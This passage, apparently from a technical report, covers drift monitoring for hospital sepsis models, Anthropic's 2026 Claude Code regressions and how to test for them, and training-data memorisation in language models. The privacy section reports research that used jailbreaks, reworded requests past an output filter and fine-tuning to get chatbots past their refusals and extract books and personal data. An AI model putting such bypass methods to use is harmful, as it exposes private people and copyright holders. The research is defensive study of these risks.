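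Much of the gap probably came from the labels, as in the American model that used health costs to stand in for health needs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A high score could therefore mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis and would learn nothing new from the alert. Later work supports this explanation. Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before treatment began. Cull and colleagues, who defined sepsis by diagnosis codes at a different hospital system, got an AUROC of 0.83.

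Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objections to the Michigan study. The company says that the threshold of 6 suited a team that wanted to flag many patients, that each hospital must set its own, and that in real use the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Changing the threshold wouldn't improve the AUROC, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The 183 patients are a better argument, but staff would have had to look into 6,971 flagged hospitalisations to find them, or about 38 for each patient.

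Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems. For each health system, they picked the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

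| Health system | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is an improvement on the first version, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14% on the same patients. But at least 74% of the flagged patients in every system did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

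The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gives no usable warning for those cases, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

False alarms matter because a nurse who gets too many may stop reading alerts. At these thresholds, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the total considerably, but it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

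*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, March 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site and had passed an independent test in four health systems (the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues). Epic is right about the sepsis studies, all three of which tested the first version, but more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, so the review is directly relevant to them. The study Epic cites also reports a low PPV and a high alert burden for the new model.

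### Testing in silence and choosing a threshold

The Michigan researchers published their results after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. Each hospital would have learned sooner how well the model performed if it had run a silent trial. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients but staff don't see the scores, so their reactions can't distort the results.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 others in 2024. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Across three standard definitions of sepsis, the share of encounters involving sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used for training,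 the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded scores from after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, which is a large improvement on the first version. But it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. A hospital that looks only at the headline AUROC could still overestimate how much warning it will get.

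The hospital then has to choose a threshold, and the table above shows why it can't copy another hospital's. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases but flagged more than a fifth of all encounters, with a PPV of 11%. Dutta and colleagues also weighed the cases caught against the false alarms, and found that the model helped only where staff consider an unnecessary check minor compared with a missed case. That is often reasonable when an alert prompts a quick look by a nurse, but less so when it prompts a course of antibiotics.

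Hospitals can flag every patient above a fixed score, as the sepsis alerts do, or a fixed share of patients, as the VHA does. With a fixed score, the workload can grow suddenly when patients get sicker. A fixed share keeps the workload steady, but the score needed for a flag changes with the patients. A hospital should therefore track the number of flags if it fixes the score, and the cutoff score if it fixes the share.

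### Watching the inputs

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they are available at once. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. Divide an input into groups, let *q* be the share of patients in a group when the model was built and *P* the share now, and add up over all groups:

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) ln(*P* / *q*).

For example, a hospital might group its patients by how many video consultations they had last year.

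| Video consultations | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| One or two | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Three or more | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual convention, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. These limits don't depend on sample size or the number of groups. If a small clinic compares two samples of 100 patients each, divided into ten groups, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, the same as in the table. The PSI is infinite if a group is empty in only one of the samples.

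The PSI works well for detecting data feed failures. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a 77-day test of a cancer model in which the PSI rose sharply and the number of predictions dropped because the feed from the patient records had failed. The team found the fault and fixed it.

The population stability index (PSI) is much less useful for judging whether predictions have become worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a simulation with six years of emergency visits in which the PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. An alarm set at that level would have been on almost constantly, giving staff little to act on.

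Kolla and colleagues found that 19 inputs to the veterans' score had shifted markedly, including telehealth use, hospital stays and several laboratory results. They retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs that had shifted most or influenced the score most, removing them first all together and then by type. The drift was no smaller on any measure because, as the arithmetic above shows, if the outcome becomes rarer and the VHA still flags a tenth of its patients, any model with the same sensitivity will have the same fall in PPV. Most of the input shifts also came between 2019 and 2020, a year after the largest drop, so an alarm on the inputs would probably have come too late and led staff to the wrong cause.

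### Watching the outcomes

The direct way to check whether a model still works is to compare its predictions with what happened. Hospitals can do this with a control chart, a tool from factories that separates lasting changes from ordinary variation. In one type, the cumulative sum chart, staff might expect a PPV of 18% and tolerate a shortfall of 1 point. Each week they subtract the actual PPV from 17% and add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero. A single week at 14% adds 3 points, which three weeks at 18% then cancel. If PPV settles at 16%, the total rises from zero by 1 point a week and reaches an alarm limit of 5 in the fifth week.

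However, the VHA has to wait 90 days for the labels that show whether its flags were right. Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier outcome that tends to change with the real one, such as survival after 5 days for a model that predicts survival after 30. The earlier outcome needn't be a perfect substitute, since a false alarm only leads to an investigation. A separate chart should track how often the predicted outcome occurs. At the VHA, that chart would have pointed to the main cause.

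The effect of acting on the predictions is harder to correct for. A hospital could hide the scores of a few randomly chosen patients and measure the model's performance on them. This is statistically the cleanest solution, but it may deprive those patients of help. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the earlier example, adding the 20 prevented cases to the 20 recorded ones restores the true PPV of 40%. The method worked in simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, needs no such correction as long as the model influences care only through its alerts.

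Calibration needs a separate check, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Staff can sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the actual rate. At the VHA, even comparing the overall averages would have revealed a problem that AUROC could not detect, because the average predicted risk was 3.7% and the observed rate was 3.0%.

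### Repairing a model or switching it off

The smallest fix is recalibration, which adjusts the scores without changing how patients rank. If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, it is enough to multiply each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. For the veterans that ratio is (2.97 / 97.03) / (3.76 / 96.24), or about 0.78, so a predicted risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) becomes about 16%.

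Recalibrating would have corrected the VHA's probabilities but would not have changed its PPV, because the same people would still be in the top tenth. To raise PPV, the VHA would have to flag fewer patients, for instance only those whose corrected risk is above a fixed threshold, and accept missing more of the patients who go on to have the predicted outcome.

Retraining on new data can improve the ranking itself, and it is the natural choice when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed permanently. But it is also riskier, because a small or noisy set of recent cases can make the model worse. Changes to a working system can backfire in other ways too, as when a coding assistant got worse after three product changes. Medical data also accumulate slowly, so Feng and colleagues think simple updates are often very effective.

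Another danger is that the new training data include patients whom staff treated because the old model scored them as high-risk. If the treatment worked, the records show high-risk patients doing well, and the retrained model may score similar patients as low-risk. As a remedy, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* proposes models that predict what would happen to a patient under a specific treatment. These models ideally need data from randomised trials, which many hospitals won't have.

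Feng and colleagues expect suppliers and hospitals to share the work of running these controls, and want an independent body to monitor performance across hospitals. A supplier can pool data from many hospitals but has an interest in finding that its product works. A hospital sees only its own patients, though it can choose the measures that matter to it. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that very few studies had tested these monitoring methods on medical data as it comes in, so the case for the controls rests more on statistical reasoning than on evidence that they work in practice.

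Finally, a hospital needs a rule for switching a model off. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found a wider increase in alerts. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

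The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Many may have been, because the remaining patients were sicker on average. Pausing the alerts was still reasonable, since even an accurate alert is of little use to a nurse who has no time to respond, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

Michigan relied on complaints, but it could have used a rule based on the number of alerts. A rule to review the model whenever the share of patients with alerts passed 1.5 times its normal level would have triggered a review in the second week after the first case, when the average share across the 24 hospitals was 15%. The rule should name the person who decides whether to turn the alerts off, and set out how staff will look for sepsis while they are off and what evidence would justify turning them back on. If a fall in PPV triggers the review,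 that person should first find out how many of the apparent false alarms were patients whom staff had treated in time.

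## Reliability: a coding assistant that got worse after three product changes

In spring 2026 the coding assistant Claude Code got worse because its provider, Anthropic, changed the software around the model, whereas hospital risk scores mostly lose accuracy because the world changes while the model stays the same. Claude Code is an agent that reads, edits and runs a programmer's files. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its standing instructions (the system prompt), carries out its commands and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives each turn.

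Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in this layer. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

| Change | In effect, according to Anthropic | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent work |
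| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

### What each change did

The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much it reasons. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. At "high" effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests found "medium" slightly worse but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. It announced the change in a dialog box and in a release note, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Anthropic had measured the loss of quality in advance but misjudged how much users would mind it.

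The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code resends the conversation, including the model's past reasoning, with every request, and Anthropic keeps a processed copy (a cache) to make this cheaper. After an hour without activity the cache has expired, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user resumed the session. Because of a bug, the software kept dropping it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If a programmer came back from lunch and asked for a repair across five files, by the third file the model's input would still include its edits but not the reasoning behind them, so it might undo its own work. The requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits early.

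The third change addressed the long outputs of a new model, Opus 4.7. A system prompt instruction limited it to 25 words between commands and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. A model builds each step on the text before it, so the limit probably removed useful working notes. Anthropic later tested the prompt with individual lines removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

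### Why it took weeks to find

A programmer who never left a session idle would not have encountered the caching bug, while a colleague could have had the bug and the lower effort at once. The dates also seem to have varied by subscription. Anthropic restored high effort for API-key, cloud, Team and Enterprise users on 7 April, according to VentureBeat's (2026) description of the log entry for that date. Anthropic listed the same change for its individual plans, Pro and Max, in its digest for the week of 20 April. If both entries are right, Max subscribers on the default setting had at least one of the three problems every day between 4 March and 20 April.

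The caching bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. Many staff used a build for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal-only experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public build.

Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) counted 11 open at once and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's). A test that starts every task in a new session can't detect this bug, however many tasks it includes.

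Anthropic began investigating user complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

### What outside users measured

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who filed a public complaint on 2 April based on logs of 6,852 sessions. Claude wrote the analysis from one user's logs, and it was published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). In early February the model read about six files for every edit. That fell to about three in the second half of February and two in March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

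Most of the fall in reading came before 4 March, so Anthropic's three changes can't explain most of it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that since 9 February the model had by default decided for itself how long to reason, which Anthropic had found generally worked better than a fixed budget. That change fits the dates better. The logs are good evidence that the assistant worked differently for this user, but one user's logs can't show that this change was responsible. The early-February baseline is also small, with about 1,200 edits against some 15,000 in the March period, and by March the user was running many more sessions at once.

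Other outside figures were less reliable. The testing group BridgeMind reported that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but its first test had 6 tasks and its second had 30. VentureBeat reports that the score fell by about 2 points on the tasks common to both. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of a security company said its staff had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure is hard to assess without knowing the method.

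Anthropic's early replies were too confident. On 11 April, a day after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, an employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company denies ever degrading its models on purpose, although lower effort does use less computing power.

### How many tests a 3-point drop needs

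The length limit passed weeks of internal tests, which is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose the old version passes 70% of test tasks and the new one passes 67%. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If testers give each version its own set of tasks, the two variances add up, and each version needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.03² ≈ 3,700 tasks.

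The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 3% means percentage points. If it means 3% of a 70% pass rate, or 2.1 points, each version needs a sample of about 7,500.

Testing both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more sensitive, because a hard task tends to be hard for both and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), half the sum above. This cuts the number of tasks needed to about 1,830, each run on both versions. In a typical result, the old version alone would pass about 220 tasks and the new version alone about 165. Both versions would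 get the same result on the rest, so those tasks would not affect the comparison.

Repeating each task also helps, because a language model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In one comparison of two closely related models, Wang found that this run-to-run noise was about six times as large as the noise from the choice of tasks. If the same ratio held for two versions of Claude Code, running each task ten times would reduce the number of tasks needed to about 230. That is 2,300 runs per version, so repetition saves the work of writing tasks but not computing time.

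All these figures assume the tasks are independent. Several tasks from one codebase provide less information than the same number from different codebases, and Miller found that ignoring this grouping can understate the margin of error by a factor of three.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of its tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, has 500 tasks. If each task is run once on both versions, even a task-by-task comparison would detect a 3-point drop only about 31% of the time. Finding "no regressions" on a test that size is therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless.

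The same noise affects research on harnesses. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 releases of another coding agent, Qwen Code, using the same model throughout. They ran 50 tasks twice on each release, and the share solved ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend. They attribute the swings to changes in the harness, but the two runs disagreed on 12% of tasks, which is enough for chance alone to produce a spread of about 10 points across 35 releases. They have stronger evidence that token use increased, from about 391,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. One release used 52% more tokens than the one before it and solved no more tasks, even though its changes had passed every automated check.

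### The bugs of 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from August and September 2025. They were in the servers that run Anthropic's models, so they affected API customers too. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next word fragment.

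The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, a 70% pass rate would have dropped by only 0.56 points, and detecting so small a drop would require running more than 50,000 tasks on both versions. Comparing results between types of server would be far more sensitive than watching the average. A routine change later raised the share of affected requests to 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

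As in 2026, the problems overlapped, the complaints looked like ordinary variation, and the company's tests missed the problems. Anthropic admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run more sensitive ones continuously on live systems. Its 2026 account doesn't mention those tests. Even if they were running, checks on the servers might not have covered a fault in the harness.

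### Controls, and who can run them

| Control | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test tasks, repeated on the live product | Yes | Yes, with its own tasks |
| Staged rollout | Yes | Only among its own staff |
| One change at a time | Yes | Only for its own settings and prompts |
| Version pinning and a change log | Yes | For the harness, but not the servers |
| Rollback | Yes | Only to an older harness |
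| User reports as a measured signal | Yes | Only from its own staff |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and running it again whenever the model, prompt or documents change. Customers may not hear about a change, so they should also run the set on a schedule. This matters most in automated pipelines, where a drop in quality can go unseen until several steps later, according to a user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A customer who runs 50 tasks once on each version can reliably detect only a drop of about 18 points. Running each task ten times per version might reduce that to 6 points. Some tasks should include an hour's pause, and the log should record tokens used as well as passes.

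A *staged rollout* to a random tenth of users limits the harm from a bad version and gives the provider a fair comparison with everyone else. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that could make the model less intelligent. But the caching change was supposed to affect only speed and cost, so it might not have qualified. A safer rule would cover every change to what the model reads. Releasing to small groups first isn't sufficient either, since Anthropic already did that in 2025.

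The length limit arrived with a new model, in the same week that Anthropic introduced a new effort level (Anthropic, 2026). A user whose results got worse couldn't have known which change was responsible. Anthropic now plans to test every change to the system prompt on each model separately.

*Pinning and rollback.* Anthropic fixed the caching bug in a new version of the program, so a customer who stayed on a version from before 26 March would probably have avoided it. But pinning a version also means missing later fixes, and most coding agents update automatically or press users to update, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues. Pinning would not have helped with the server bugs of 2025. Outsiders can sometimes detect changes on the server from the probabilities that an API reports for each fragment of text, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows. However, only some APIs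 report these probabilities, and a change in them doesn't show whether the answers got worse. Providers can also roll back a change that they only suspect of causing a problem, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4 in 2025 after failing to reproduce the suspected bug.

*User reports.* Anthropic says users' reports led it to the 2026 problems. To use reports as a measurement, a provider could count complaints per thousand sessions and plot them on the kind of control chart that suits hospital scores, with a separate chart for each version and type of session. Viral posts inflate complaints, so the provider should also count how often users interrupt the agent. In benvanik's logs, interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand commands between early February and mid-March. A rise after 26 March in resumed sessions but not in new ones would have suggested to Anthropic that the caching change was responsible.

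## Privacy: language models that repeat their training data

Developers want a language model to learn grammar, facts and style from its training text and then write something new, but most large models also memorise some passages word for word. Because much of the text comes from the open web, some of those passages contain people's names, addresses and phone numbers. A model that has memorised someone's phone number shows no sign of it, and can work well for years before anyone finds a prompt that brings the number out.

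### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first large demonstration used GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers generated 600,000 pieces of text with the model and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised. Web searches and a check by OpenAI against the training data confirmed 604 of them. Of these, 46 named people in text that was not news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, so a model may still contain a page's contents after someone has had the page taken down.

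Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent $200 to extract more than 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT. The longest was over 4,000 characters, and the passages included personal details of dozens of people. The attack used a type of prompt that made the chatbot drop its conversational style. In a first test, before they found this prompt, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output belonged to a 50-token stretch copied from known web text, less than for the smallest open model they examined. When they checked 15,000 outputs from the attack, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, but that rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

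The result also exposed a weakness in the usual test for memorisation, which gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it completes the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages the researchers had already extracted from it. A related model without chat training completed 75% of the same passages. The chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, and a developer who ran only the usual test on the chatbot would have missed nearly all of it.

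### Whole books from commercial models

Much recent work uses books, partly because of copyright lawsuits and partly because a long match is better evidence of memorisation than a short one. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 200 books on 14 models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

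Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters that are meant to stop them from repeating training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four chatbots the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Two complied at once, but the others needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the best result for the Harry Potter novel, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

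| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the novel | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results do not rank the models. They also chose mostly books that Llama had memorised heavily, and even so, most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and none could continue even its opening. All four models are now old, but the experiment shows that four large providers' safeguards failed to some degree at the same time.

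Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted more text by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of books that were not among the examples. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, whereas after training on machine-written stories they reproduced very little.

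The 85–90% includes short matches, because Liu and colleagues counted any run of five or more matching words, collected over 100 attempts at each excerpt. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the average coverage of other authors' books was 48.5%, but about three quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of a book. There were large exceptions, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

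### Telling memory from a good guess

Short matches are weak evidence because a good model can often guess how a sentence ends. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing each training passage with similar passages that the model has never seen. Score every passage by how likely the model is to produce it. If *N* is the number of unseen passages and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the training passage, then

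*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1).

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score as high, *p* is 0.5%, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. The model OLMo 2 32B correctly supplied the last 10 tokens of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as it did for training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was prediction.

Personal details are especially easy to guess. Anyone who knows a person's name and employer can often work out the email address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the text that came before each item in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number one digit away from the phone number. Without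 such clues, the rate fell to almost zero.

Other results show real leakage. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending the open model GPT-J 5,000 prompts that named nobody. Its replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails that was in the model's training data. The two findings are probably compatible, because addresses in an email archive recur across many messages, while most addresses on the web appear only a few times. If this explains the difference, the people most at risk are those whose details appear in many documents, and the average person's risk is small.

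### Why models memorise

Grammar and general knowledge help a model predict the next words of an ordinary sentence, but it can predict the digits of an account number only by storing them. Carlini and colleagues recovered a random string of 87 characters from a language model. The string occurred ten times in the training data, all in one document.

Repeated text in the training data increases memorisation because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues list 13 web addresses that one training document repeated between 8 and 359 times. The largest version of GPT-2 produced the ten that occurred at least 33 times and none of the other three. Training on the same data several times also increases memorisation.

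Larger models also repeat more of their training data. The smallest GPT-2, with about a thirteenth as many weights, produced none of the 13 addresses under the same conditions. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, copied text made up 0.29% of the output of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and 0.79% for the version with 65 billion. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* estimates that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data.

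Developers can't rely on the standard check for overfitting to detect memorisation. The check compares a model's average error on training text with its average error on new text. For GPT-2 the two averages were nearly the same, because the model had memorised too few passages to change the training average noticeably.

### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model on letters to its HIV patients, proof that one letter was in the data would reveal the patient's diagnosis, even if the model never repeated a word of it. A typical attack checks whether the model predicts a text better than its wording would suggest.

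These attacks work poorly on large models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 of them on the OLMo 2 models, and the best had an average AUROC of only 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that no attack did significantly better than chance on the Pythia models. Some earlier studies found AUROCs of about 0.8, but their training texts were older than their comparison texts, so an attack could succeed just by recognising when a text was written.

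Better attacks exist, but they require training many models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models to learn how predictions change when a text is in the training data. The AUROC still stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Training one model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between the texts that this attack identifies and those that an attacker can extract, so a developer has to test for both membership inference and extraction.

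A chatbot can also expose information it never trained on. A company may leak its conversation logs, a user may publish a private chat by sharing a link, or an assistant may look up a document that the person asking has no right to see. An attacker may also take data through the assistant's tools, which is a security failure. Changing the training doesn't prevent any of these leaks. Controlling them requires access rights on each document, short storage periods and private settings by default.

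### Cleaning, filtering and unlearning

Developers can remove personal details before training, using software that searches for items such as names and email addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this a first line of defence because "some private data will always slip through". The software can recognise a phone number by its format, but it may miss a phrase that identifies somebody, such as "the headmaster's eldest daughter".

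Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicates only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text in the Pythia models, despite the effect of repetition on memorisation. They attribute this to a coarse method of deduplication, which can leave repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. All the repeated web addresses that GPT-2 memorised were in one document, so deleting duplicate documents would not have removed them.

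An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected text and blocks matches. Gemini's filter stopped some of Ahmed and colleagues' requests until they adjusted the settings and wording. A filter for personal details would need a list of them, which attackers would want to steal. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Refusals have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues compared two published versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The original readily reproduced books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. After fine-tuning on Murakami's writing, the second version reproduced most of the text that the original had.

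Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a given passage. Retraining without the passage is certain to work but very expensive for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper edits. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) proposes one that targets memorised personal details. Before editing, GPT-J correctly completed 16% of the email addresses and 4% of the phone numbers in its training data, and it completed more when given longer prompts.

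Unlearning requires the developer to know what to remove, and a model that no longer outputs a detail in response to one prompt may still output it in response to another, as happened with ChatGPT. A fair test of unlearning would therefore use several kinds of prompt and repeat them after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues add that if a model guessed an address from a name, there is no stored address to delete.

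### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on which attack somebody thinks of. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy.

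Suppose an observer thinks a record is as likely to be in the training data as not, and δ is small enough to ignore. Seeing the model can then multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, or 88% confidence. With ε = 8, they can reach 2,981:1, or 99.97%, so a model can meet the formal definition of differential privacy with almost no guaranteed protection. These are upper bounds for a perfect attacker, and real attacks usually fall far below them.

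To train a language model this way, developers calculate how each example would change the weights, cap the size of that change, add up the changes from a large batch, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides most of the effect of any one example, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share.

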